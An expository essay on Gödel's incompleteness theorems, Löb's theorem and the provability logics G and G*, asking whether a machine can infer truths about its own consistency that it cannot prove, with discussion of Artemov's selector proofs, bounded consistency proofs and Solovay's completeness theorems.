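# How a formal system can infer truths about itself that it cannot prove

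## The question and the terms it needs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A short computer program can print its theorems one after another, forever. If PA contains no contradiction, the program will never print "0 = 1". The claim that it never will can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is free of contradiction, the program will never print that sentence either. Most mathematicians believe the sentence anyway. The question is whether a machine could also reach it, and other truths like it, by guessing, checking and revising when it cannot prove them.

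### A machine that prints theorems

PA has two sorts of axioms. A handful specify how counting, addition and multiplication work, for example that 0 is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and that x + 0 = x. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. There is one such axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but a program can recognise them by their form. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) gives a proof checker in a few lines of pseudocode. It rejects the list if any line is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines, and otherwise accepts it if the last line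 is the sentence to be proved.

The printing program goes through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, runs the checker on each, and prints the last line of every string that passes. It prints every theorem after a finite time, because every theorem has a proof of finite length. It never prints a sentence that is not a theorem, but waiting cannot by itself show that a sentence will never be printed.

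Below, a *theory* is any system with a mechanical proof check of this kind. Theories contain ordinary arithmetic unless the text says otherwise, and T stands for an arbitrary theory. A *machine* is a program that asserts sentences. A *proving machine*, such as the printing program, asserts the theorems of a theory and nothing else.

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. A theory that proves both "0 = 0" and its negation is inconsistent, and in classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. A toy theory whose only axiom is "1 + 1 = 3" is consistent, since no other axiom fixes what "+" means, but it is not sound. Even serious theories can be inconsistent. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gottlob Frege's axioms turned out to be inconsistent,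 and many mathematicians were therefore wary of ZFC, now the standard theory of sets, when it was new.

### Sentences and proofs as numbers

PA has vocabulary only for numbers, not for sentences or proofs. Gödel got around this by giving every string of symbols a number. In the textbook's version of his scheme, the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 5, so "0 = 0" yields the codes 1, 5, 1. These become the exponents of the first three primes, giving 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the sentence from 2430. The same method turns a list of sentences into a number, with the sentences' own numbers as exponents, so the list whose single entry is "0 = 0" becomes 2²⁴³⁰. Oberhoff prefers to read a string directly as a number in base k, where k is the size of the alphabet, much as hexadecimal notation uses the letters A to F as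 digits. The argument works with either scheme, as long as a program can translate both ways.

Facts about symbols then become facts about numbers. In the textbook's scheme, the variables have the numbers 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "n codes a variable" means "n = 2¹²⁺²ʸ for some y". Checking a proof takes many more steps but is just as mechanical, and the language of arithmetic can express every mechanical test. So that language has a formula that is true of two numbers exactly when the first codes a PA proof of the sentence that the second codes.

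"PA proves p" can be written as the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of p", which logicians abbreviate as □p. If ⊥ is a fixed absurdity such as "0 = 1", then ¬□⊥ means that no number codes a proof of ⊥, or in other words that PA proves no contradiction. This sentence is usually called Con(PA), and Con(T) is the corresponding sentence for a theory T.

### What a search can settle

Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by the quantifiers ("some", "every") that stand in front of a mechanical test.

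- Σ1: "Some positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² = 2y² + 1." Some number, or group of numbers, passes the test.
- Π1: "No positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² = 2y²." Every number, or group of numbers, passes the test, which here is the test of not satisfying the equation.
- Π2: "Beyond every number lies a pair of primes that differ by 2." An "every" stands in front of a "some".

The denial of that last sentence, "from some number on, no such pair occurs", is Σ2, with a "some" in front of an "every".

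PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If such a sentence is true, some example makes it true; for the one above, x = 3 and y = 2 work, since 9 = 8 + 1. Checking the example is a finite computation, and PA can reproduce any finite computation line by line. For instance, if S0, "the successor of 0", stands for 1, the axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y) give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, which is 1 + 1 = 2. Oberhoff shows that this works for every computable function. It works even in Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of PA without induction that is too weak to prove that x + y always equals y + x. Once PA has proved that the example passes the test, it can conclude that some number does.

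PA is not guaranteed to prove a true Π1 sentence. Checking pairs of numbers one at a time would never establish that x² = 2y² has no solution in positive integers, because there are infinitely many pairs. PA proves this sentence by a general argument, but for some true Π1 sentences its axioms give no such argument. A search can only refute a Π1 sentence, by finding a counterexample. Every false Π1 sentence has one, and PA can verify it by calculation.

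Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence, since it amounts to "every number fails to code a PA proof of 0 = 1". If PA were inconsistent, the printing program would eventually print a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the program never will, but no finite part of the printout rules out a later contradiction.

### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorems rest on the *diagonal lemma*. For any property of sentences that the language of arithmetic can express, the lemma supplies a sentence D such that the theory proves "D holds if and only if the sentence with D's number has the property". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives an English analogue. Diagonalizing a predicate means putting its own quotation in front of it, as in "'is English' is English". Diagonalizing the predicate "has a diagonalization that is not provable" produces a sentence about that predicate's diagonalization, which is the sentence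 itself. It is true exactly if it is not provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against making too much of the self-reference. The lemma guarantees that D and the statement about D's number have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

The first incompleteness theorem states that every consistent theory T with enough arithmetic leaves some sentence undecided, meaning that T proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Gödel's example applies the lemma to the property of being unprovable in T, which gives a sentence that is true exactly when T does not prove it. If T is consistent, it does not prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency to show that T does not prove the negation either. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by changing the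 sentence.

According to the second theorem, a consistent T does not prove Con(T). *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem does undermine David Hilbert's plan to prove strong theories consistent using only elementary and uncontroversial mathematics, because if ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), no weaker theory contained in ZFC proves it either.

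The second theorem also gives a less artificial example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. Suppose PA is consistent. Then PA does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory is unsound because it proves a false statement, that some number codes a PA proof of "0 = 1". It also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code such a proof.

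How one expresses consistency matters too. Rosser counted a number as a proof of p only if no smaller number codes a proof of not-p. This doesn't change which sentences have proofs in a consistent theory. Yet PA proves the consistency sentence built on Rosser's definition because, as Oberhoff explains, every theory counts as "consistent" under that definition, including the inconsistent ones. Con(T) always means the sentence built on the ordinary notion of proof.

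### Unprovable in what?

The first incompleteness theorem concerns proof in a particular theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that it reveals truths nobody can prove. Any sentence has a proof in a theory that takes it as an axiom, so PA plus Con(PA) proves Con(PA) in one line, but this new theory does not prove its own consistency sentence. ZFC provides more informative examples. It proves Con(PA) and also Goodstein's theorem, a statement about certain sequences of natural numbers that PA cannot prove.

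An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, whichever axioms anyone adopts. "A truth about itself that the machine cannot prove" means a true sentence about T that is not a theorem of T. A machine with stronger axioms may be able to prove it.

### Proving, inferring and knowing

To *prove* a sentence is to derive it from the axioms, and a proving machine never withdraws a theorem. To *infer* a sentence is to assert it on evidence and be ready to withdraw it. An *inductive machine* may do both. Such a machine could watch the printout of PA's theorems, assert Con(PA), and withdraw it only if "0 = 1" appears. Gödel's second theorem allows this because it limits only what can be proved in T, the theory from which the machine draws its proofs, and not what a program may assert on other grounds. The asserted sentence is about the machine only in a restricted sense,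 since it concerns T and not the machine's guesses.

*The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Bruno Marchal, 2004) takes its definition of knowing from Plato's *Theaetetus*. A machine believes p if it asserts p, and it knows p if it asserts p and p is true. A sound machine thus knows everything it proves, although by Löb's theorem it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Even a lucky guess counts as knowledge under this definition. Marchal also says that a machine *bets* on p if it believes p and p is consistent with its beliefs. In his formal treatment, the machine's beliefs are its theorems, so a consistent machine cannot bet on its own consistency in this sense. This definition of betting therefore does not cover the revisable guess described earlier.

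In a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel considered a more demanding kind of knowledge. He argued that someone who perceives with certainty that a set of axioms is correct also perceives with the same certainty that it is consistent, and so has an insight that the axioms do not yield. The weak point is the perception, since Frege also took his axioms to be correct, and they turned out to be inconsistent. An inductive machine asserts things without claiming certainty, and withdraws an assertion when it finds evidence against it.

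### Marchal's claim

The sharpest statement of the proposal that a machine can infer by induction truths it cannot prove is in a message from Marchal (2011) to the Everything List, an internet discussion group. He had written there that he measures a machine's competence at learning by the classes of computable functions it can identify from finite samples of inputs and outputs, and another member asked for references. In his reply, Marchal lists the founding papers of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, by E. M. Gold, by L. and M. Blum, and by J. Case and C. Smith, and adds a remark about two logics, G and G*. G covers what a machine can prove about its own provability, and G* covers what is true of that provability if the machine is sound. Marchal writes that the difference between them formalizes "an easy set of inferable but non provable self-referential truth". He attributes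 the inference to inductive "Löbian" machines, which have enough arithmetic to prove Löb's theorem about themselves.

This claim comes from a mailing-list message, which gives no proof and does not define "inferable" for sentences of this kind. On the loosest reading, the claim is trivially true, because a programmer can hard-code a program to output Con(PA), a truth that PA does not prove, without the program inferring anything. The theory Marchal cites has a stricter standard, under which a learner succeeds only if its method works across a whole class of cases. For consistency, this requires a single method that takes any theory, consistent or not, and ends with the right verdict on it.

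Consistency is also the most favourable case in the gap. Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, so if we wrongly guess that it is true, a search will find a counterexample after a finite time. But G* also endorses the principle "if T proves p, then p" for every sentence p, with any number of quantifiers. If p is a false Π2 sentence, like the one about pairs of primes could be, it may have no counterexample that a finite search would recognise, so we can't rely on waiting for one as we would wait for "0 = 1" to appear.

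## Löb's theorem: why a machine cannot prove that its proofs are trustworthy

If T is sound, then □p → p ("if T proves p, then p") is true for every sentence p. Logicians call this principle *reflection*. If T could prove reflection for every p, it would have shown that its own proofs never lead to a falsehood. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove □p → p only when it can already prove p, so a consistent T cannot prove reflection for every p.

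If T proves p, then T also proves the reflection principle for p, "if T proves p, then p", because any conditional that ends in p follows from p. The principle would be useful for sentences that are still open, such as the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Nobody knows whether PA proves this conjecture. If it doesn't, then by Löb's theorem PA also doesn't prove "if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

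### Three conditions on provability

Löb's proof needs only three facts about □. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first stated such conditions in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified them.

- P1: If T proves p, then T proves □p.
- P2: T proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- P3: T proves □p → □□p.

P1 holds because if T proves p, then □p is a true Σ1 sentence, and T proves all of those. P2 holds because a proof of p → q, followed by a proof of p and then the line q, is a proof of q, and T can prove this using codes for proofs. P3 is P1 turned into a theorem of T, which states that if p has a proof, so does □p. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a full proof that PA satisfies P3 takes about a dozen pages.

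P1 applies only to sentences that T proves. It does not mean that T proves p → □p for every p. That implication is false whenever p is true but unprovable.

Some other notions also satisfy the conditions. The textbook's example is the property of being a sentence. PA proves its own consistency under both Rosser's notion of proof and Solomon Feferman's alternative notion of provability, so each of these must violate at least one of the conditions.

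### The proof

Suppose T proves □p → p for some sentence p. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence k that T proves is equivalent to "if k is provable, then p". T then proves each of the following lines.

1. k ↔ (□k → p), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(k → (□k → p)), from line 1 by P1.
3. □k → □(□k → p), from line 2 by P2.
4. □k → (□□k → □p), from line 3 by P2.
5. □k → □□k, by P3.
6. □k → □p, from lines 4 and 5.
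7. □k → p, from line 6 and the assumption □p → p.
8. k, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □k, from line 8 by P1.
10. p, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption comes in only at line 7. The first six lines hold for any p, even a false one.

The textbook compares the argument with Curry's paradox, which seems to prove anything, for instance that the moon is made of cheese. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, the moon is made of cheese". Suppose S is true. Then both S and its "if" part hold, so the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if S is true, the moon is made of cheese. But that is what S states, so S is true, and the moon is made of cheese. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because arithmetic has no formula for "is true" that covers all its sentences. It does have a formula for "is provable", but with that formula the argument only reaches "p is provable" at line 6, where Curry's argument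 reaches "p". Reflection for p, which states that if p is provable then p is true, supplies the missing step.

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable in T, unlike Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. Löb showed that it is. Since T proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

### The student and the islander

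Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* replaces theories with reasoners and theorems with beliefs. The reasoners visit an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Löb's proof fits this setting well.

A student is worried about an exam. He believes that if he ever believes he will pass, he will pass. He also draws the logical consequences of his beliefs, notices what he believes, and knows that he does both. An islander tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, you will pass."

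The student thinks it over. "Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe that I will pass. And if I believe that I will pass, I will pass. So if I ever believe he is a knight, I will pass. That is what he said, so he is a knight. Now I believe he is a knight, so I will pass."

The islander corresponds to k, and passing the exam corresponds to p. The student has learned nothing about the exam, and his conclusion may be wrong if confidence does not help him. He could have avoided the conclusion by staying off the island, but there is no way to avoid k in T, because the diagonal lemma supplies a suitable k for every p.

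Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if he believes "if I believe p, then p" only when he believes p. He shows that no consistent modest reasoner of the relevant kind ever believes in his own consistency. Such a reasoner need not believe that he is inconsistent, and he never will if he is also *stable*. A reasoner is stable if, whenever he believes that he believes p, he does believe p. A sound theory is stable. If PA is consistent, PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is not stable, because it proves that it proves a contradiction but doesn't prove one.

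### What T can and cannot prove about its own consistency

When p is the absurdity ⊥, reflection for p is □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥, or Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The same reasoning applies to more than consistency. Suppose T proves ¬□q for some sentence q. Then T also proves □q → q, because it has refuted the antecedent, and by Löb's theorem T proves q. By P1 it then proves □q, which contradicts ¬□q, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that any given sentence is unprovable in T, even when the sentence is "0 = 1" or "2 + 2 = 5".

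T can nevertheless prove a conditional form of Gödel's second theorem about itself, namely that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). With ⊥ in place of p, the sentence k from Löb's proof is equivalent to ¬□k, so it is Gödel's sentence, and line 6 becomes □k → □⊥. The contrapositive is Con(T) → ¬□k, and hence Con(T) → k. By P1 and P2, T proves □Con(T) → □k, so by line 6 it proves □Con(T) → □⊥. The contrapositive of this is Con(T) → ¬□Con(T). The machine cannot prove Con(T), however, so it can never use this implication to derive ¬□Con(T).

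### Every instance without the general sentence

T can prove a weaker form of reflection. For each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of p, then p". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits this observation to Gödel. If n codes a proof of p, then T proves p and therefore the conditional. If n does not, T refutes the "if" part by calculation, which also proves the conditional.

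Let p be "0 = 1", and write C(n) for "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". T proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. Con(T) is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)".

Together, these theorems still do not prove Con(T), because a proof can use only finitely many of them. Induction would help if T could prove that C(x) always implies C(x + 1), but learning that one number does not code a proof of "0 = 1" gives no information about the next number. Smullyan compares this to a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks. The cheque is bad if no bank will cash it, but no finite number of refusals can prove that it is bad, because the person who wrote it can always point to the banks that remain.

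Logicians also explain the gap with *nonstandard models*, which are structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. PA proves only what holds in all structures that satisfy its axioms. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) fails in some of these structures, because an extra element meets the arithmetical definition of a code for a proof of "0 = 1", although it doesn't correspond to any actual list of sentences. C(0), C(1) and the rest still hold in these structures, since each concerns only an ordinary number.

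### Would a uniform proof of the instances be enough?

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that Con(PA) is the wrong sentence to try to prove. On his reading, Hilbert treated consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2), … and wanted a procedure that certifies each derivation as free of contradiction, and a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls this combination a *selector proof*. In PA it consists of a computable function s and a PA proof of the sentence "for every x, s(x) codes a PA proof of C(x)".

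Artemov then constructs a function that turns any PA derivation into a PA proof that "0 = 1" does not occur in that derivation. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences at once, but for each level of complexity it can define truth for the sentences up to that level. Given a derivation, the function finds a level high enough for every sentence in it. It then writes out a PA proof that each line of the derivation is true by that level's definition and that "0 = 1" is not, so "0 = 1" is not one of the lines. PA can prove that the function succeeds on every input.

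Mathematicians accept proofs of this form elsewhere. The principle of complete induction lets one assume that a property holds for all numbers smaller than x when proving it for x. Textbooks derive it from ordinary induction by a recipe that works for each property separately. No single sentence of PA covers all properties, yet people readily say that PA proves complete induction. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, adds that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency, since adding it to PA yields new theorems and adding all its instances does not. He concludes that Gödel's theorem does not prevent theorem provers or AI systems from verifying themselves.

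Critics questioned how much such a proof establishes. In the mailing-list thread *Provability of Consistency* (2019), Timothy Chow attacked the looser principle that a scheme is provable by elementary means if each of its instances is. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a calculation can settle each instance. If someone proved the conjecture by any means, the looser principle would therefore make it provable by elementary means. Artemov's definition avoids this by requiring PA itself to prove that the recipe works.

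But for consistency, that requirement is very easy to meet. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out that a fragment of PA proves "T proves C(n) for every n" for any theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic, including PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including C(n). If T is consistent, C(n) is true and T proves it by calculation. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Heck had analysed a notion Artemov himself rejected, and that his own proposal was different.

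The proposal requires an explicit function, but Heck's two cases supply one. The function checks whether x codes a proof of "0 = 1". If it does, the function derives C(x) from the contradiction, and if not, it proves C(x) by calculation. In his 2024 paper, Artemov grants that this function fits the formal definition but dismisses it as a fake, because it would deliver a "proof" of C(x) even if x did code a proof of "0 = 1". His own function comes from a real argument about the truth of each line. Telling the two functions apart takes an informal judgement. Artemov answers that Gödel's theorem needs one too, since only an informal judgement gives us reason to prefer the ordinary consistency sentence to Rosser's.

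I find a result of Gadsby's more telling than either side's choice of words.

For a property F that a mechanical test can check, T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when T proves "if Con(T), then F(x) for every x". With C in place of F, the condition becomes "if Con(T), then Con(T)", which is a tautology, so the existence of a selector proof gives no reassurance to someone who doubts that T is consistent. The condition also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently.

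Artemov's construction lets a proving machine certify any particular derivation. To get from "for every x, T proves C(x)" to "for every x, C(x)", the machine would need reflection for all the instances at once, which a consistent T cannot prove because it would yield Con(T). Whether to call the construction a "consistency proof" is partly a matter of terminology, but Con(T) is still a truth that T does not prove.

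### How long a bounded consistency proof must be

Let Con(T, n) be the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". If T is consistent, it proves each of these sentences, at worst by checking every string of up to n symbols. This search quickly becomes impractical, since even a two-symbol alphabet gives more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000.

Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T has much shorter proofs. Pudlák recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) that Friedman showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, every T-proof of Con(T, n) has length at least n^ε. If ε were 1/2, for example, a proof excluding contradictions of up to a million symbols would need at least a thousand symbols. Pudlák later showed that proofs of polynomial length exist, so the answer to Friedman's question is yes.

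The short proofs use truth definitions of limited complexity, as Artemov's function does. In the handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák uses a truth definition that works for derivations of up to n symbols. T proves that if all lines are true in derivations of size x, the same holds for size x + 1, and the proof applies this step n times. A larger n needs a new truth definition, so the proofs do not combine into a single proof of Con(T). The method works for PA and standard set theory. For theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák improves the upper bound to a constant multiple of n.

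The lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If T proved Con(T), it could derive each Con(T, n) by substituting n into the general statement. A binary numeral for n has about log n digits, so the length of these proofs would grow only like log n, which is less than the lower bound of n^ε for large n.

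A short proof in T is of little use to someone who distrusts T. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary sceptic called Ulphia, who finds only bounded statements such as Con(PA, n) meaningful. She would want a proof in some weaker system that she accepts. Pudlák and others conjecture that such proofs grow faster than any polynomial in n. If they are right, any proof that Ulphia could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, and she might reasonably keep searching for a longer contradiction. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in the theory of computation. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports a related conjecture of Pudlák's, that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T + Con(T).

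### Weaker arithmetic and shorter proofs

Löb's theorem requires that T contain enough arithmetic to satisfy the three conditions and that □ cover proofs of every length. One might try to avoid its conclusion by dropping either requirement.

By giving up some arithmetic, the logician Dan Willard built consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They replace addition and multiplication as basic operations with subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than their inputs. Such a theory can express "x times y is z", but it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Combining proofs produces large code numbers, and without multiplication the theory cannot show that all the codes it needs exist, so the usual proof of the derivability conditions fails.

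Each of Willard's theories has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from its axioms, including this one, so its consistency is assumed rather than derived from the other axioms. The hard part was to show that this axiom doesn't produce a contradiction, as it would in PA. The versions that can prove that any two numbers have a sum must also use a narrower notion of proof, one without intermediate lemmas. A machine of this kind can assert its own consistency, but it cannot do ordinary arithmetic, and its assertion gives no one else evidence that it is consistent.

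Limiting the length of proofs looks more promising. For a fixed limit n, T proves "if T has a proof of p with at most n symbols, then p" for every p, since only finitely many candidates need checking. But when p is "0 = 1", this sentence is Con(T, n), so by Friedman's bound its proof must have at least n^ε symbols. A machine with limited time would be better served by one short argument that covers all limits at once.

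*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that Löb's theorem has a counterpart for machines limited to proofs of bounded length. The counterpart applies to a family of sentences p(1), p(2), p(3), … and a length limit that increases with k. Roughly, suppose T proves that, for all large k, p(k) is true if it has a proof within the limit. If the limit grows fast enough, T then proves p(k) for all large k. So T can again give a general guarantee for bounded proofs of these sentences only if it can already prove p(k) for all large k.

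Critch uses the theorem to get programs to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. A short proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so reflection for "both cooperate" holds by design. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so the programs find it and cooperate. In earlier schemes, each program checked that the other was an exact copy of itself, while Critch's programs can also cooperate with partners whose code is different.

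## A mechanical list of truths the machine cannot prove: the logics G and G*

By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove reflection for every sentence. Reflection is one of many general statements about what T proves. T can prove some of these, such as "if T proves p, then T proves that it proves p". If T is consistent, it cannot prove others, such as "T does not prove its own consistency". The logic G contains all statements of this kind that T can prove, and G* contains all those that are true if T is sound. A program can decide membership in either logic, so a machine can list, without guessing, truths about itself that it cannot prove.

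### The axioms of G

The formulas of both logics are built from letters p, q, r and so on, the absurdity ⊥, the connectives of ordinary logic, and □. A formula becomes a claim about T, called a *translation* of the formula, when we replace each letter with an arithmetical sentence, ⊥ with "0 = 1", and □ with "T proves". The formula □p → p has infinitely many translations, one for each choice of p. A formula without letters has only one. For example, the only translation of ¬□⊥ is Con(T).

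G has three kinds of axioms:

- all tautologies, such as A → A;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A.

Its two rules are *modus ponens*, which derives B from A and A → B, and *necessitation*, which derives □A from A. The second axiom corresponds to condition P2 from the proof of Löb's theorem, and necessitation corresponds to P1. The third axiom is Löb's theorem as a statement that T itself proves: if T proves reflection for A, then T proves A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this principle first appeared in modal form in 1963, in a paper by T. J. Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic.

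Condition P3, □A → □□A, is not among the axioms because it follows from them. Let B be A ∧ □A. If A holds, then □B → B holds, because □B implies □A. By necessitation and the second axiom, □A therefore implies □(□B → B). By the third axiom, □(□B → B) implies □B, which implies □□A. The long proof that PA satisfies P3 is still needed, since the usual proof that PA proves the third axiom relies on P3.

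### Why G* has only one rule

G* contains all theorems of G and the reflection formula □A → A for every A. Its only rule is modus ponens. With necessitation as well, it would yield a contradiction in five lines:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, a reflection formula.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, an axiom of G.
4. □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊥, from lines 1 and 4.

The mistake is in line 2. Line 1 is Con(T), which is true for any consistent theory T, but line 2 means that T proves Con(T). Necessitation is safe in G because T proves every translation of a theorem of G. The translations of theorems of G* are true, but T need not prove them.

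In *The Logic of Provability*, a chapter of a handbook of proof theory, Japaridze and de Jongh (1998) write L and S for G and G*, and many other authors write GL and GLS.

### Solovay's two theorems

Logicians knew in the early 1970s that PA proves every translation of a theorem of G, but they did not know whether G proves every modal formula whose translations are all provable in PA. Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, showed that it does. He also showed that G* proves exactly the modal formulas whose translations are all true.

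- First theorem: G proves A if and only if T proves every translation of A.
- Second theorem: G* proves A if and only if every translation of A is true.

For a sound machine, the first theorem means that G contains all the laws expressible in this language that the machine can prove about its own provability. The second means that G* contains all the true ones, whether or not the machine can prove them. The formulas in G* but not in G are therefore the true laws about its own provability that the machine cannot prove.

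The second theorem requires T to be sound, but the first requires less. De Jongh and others showed in 1991 that the first theorem holds for any theory that proves no false Σ1 sentence, has induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers, and proves that 2ˣ exists for every x. So PA and ZFC have the same G if ZFC proves no false Σ1 sentence, even though ZFC proves far more about numbers.

Both theorems are about formulas that hold whatever sentences the letters stand for, so G* does not list all the truths that T does not prove. For example, Goodstein's theorem is true and PA does not prove it, but as a formula it would be just the letter p, which does not hold for every sentence.

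### A test for membership in G

Logicians test formulas of G on finite trees. Each tree branches upward from a single root, and its points are called *worlds*. At each world, some letters are true and the others are false. The connectives work as usual, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world above it, however far up. At a world with nothing above it, □A is true for every A, including ⊥.

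Löb's axiom holds at every world of such a tree. Suppose □A is false at a world w. Then A is false somewhere above w, and since the tree is finite, we can choose a world v above w where A is false but true everywhere above v. So □A is true at v while A is false there. Hence □A → A fails at v, and □(□A → A) fails at w. Reflection, however, fails in a tree with a single world, where □⊥ is true and ⊥ is false.

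Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that G proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite tree. To test a formula, a program only needs to search trees up to a certain depth, so the search always ends. The memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, though the running time may grow much faster. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022), Maggesi and Perini Brogi implemented a decision procedure for G in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If a formula is a theorem of G, the procedure returns a checked proof of that fact. Otherwise, it returns the information needed to build a tree in which the formula fails.

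### From a tree to an unprovable sentence

The hard half of Solovay's first theorem is that if G does not prove A, then A has a translation that T does not prove. Solovay constructs this translation from a tree in which A is false at the root.

We call the root world 1 and add a new world 0 below it. A computable walk starts at world 0. At each step n, the walk moves to a world w above its current position if n codes a T-proof of the sentence "the walk does not end at w". Otherwise it stays where it is. The walk's definition refers to the walk itself, which is legitimate for the same reason that Gödel's sentence is.

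The walk can only move upward in a finite tree, so it must eventually stop, and T can prove this. If T is sound, the walk never leaves world 0, since it could end at another world w only after T had proved that it would not end there. But T cannot prove, for any other world, that the walk does not end there. If it could, the walk would eventually reach the code of that proof and leave world 0.

We translate each letter p as "the walk ends at a world where p is true". T can prove that if the walk ends at world 1, the translation of A is false. So if T could prove the translation of A, it could also prove that the walk does not end at world 1. T cannot prove that, so it cannot prove the translation of A.

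### Reducing G* to G

The definition of G* allows a derivation to use any number of reflection formulas, for formulas of any length, so it does not give an obvious test for membership. Solovay found that only a few of them matter. To test A, list all the parts of A that begin with □, including A itself if it does. Call them □B₁, …, □Bₘ. Then A is in G* exactly when G proves

(□B₁ → B₁) ∧ … ∧ (□Bₘ → Bₘ) → A.

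If G proves this implication, A is in G* by modus ponens. *The Logic of Provability*, a set of course notes that shares its title with the handbook chapter, uses the walk to prove the other direction. If G does not prove the implication, some tree has a root, world 1, where all the listed reflection formulas are true and A is false. The proof adds a world 0 below world 1, with the same letters true there. Every part of A then has the same truth value at both worlds. For a part □B, world 1 is the only world above 0 that is not above 1, and if □B is true at 1, the reflection formula makes B true there too. So A is also false at world 0. The walk does in fact stay at world 0, so the corresponding translation of A is false, and A is not in G*.

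The test is easy to carry out by hand for short formulas.

**¬□⊥** means "T is consistent". Its only part that begins with □ is □⊥, so it is in G* if G proves (□⊥ → ⊥) → ¬□⊥. G does prove this, because □⊥ → ⊥ and ¬□⊥ are two ways of writing the same thing. But ¬□⊥ is not in G, since it fails in the tree with one world.

The formula **¬□¬□⊥** means that T does not prove its own consistency. Its boxed subformulas are □¬□⊥ and □⊥. Suppose □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □(□⊥ → ⊥). Then Löb's axiom gives □⊥, and the reflection formula □⊥ → ⊥ gives a contradiction. The formula is therefore in G*. But it is false in the one-world tree, so it is not in G.

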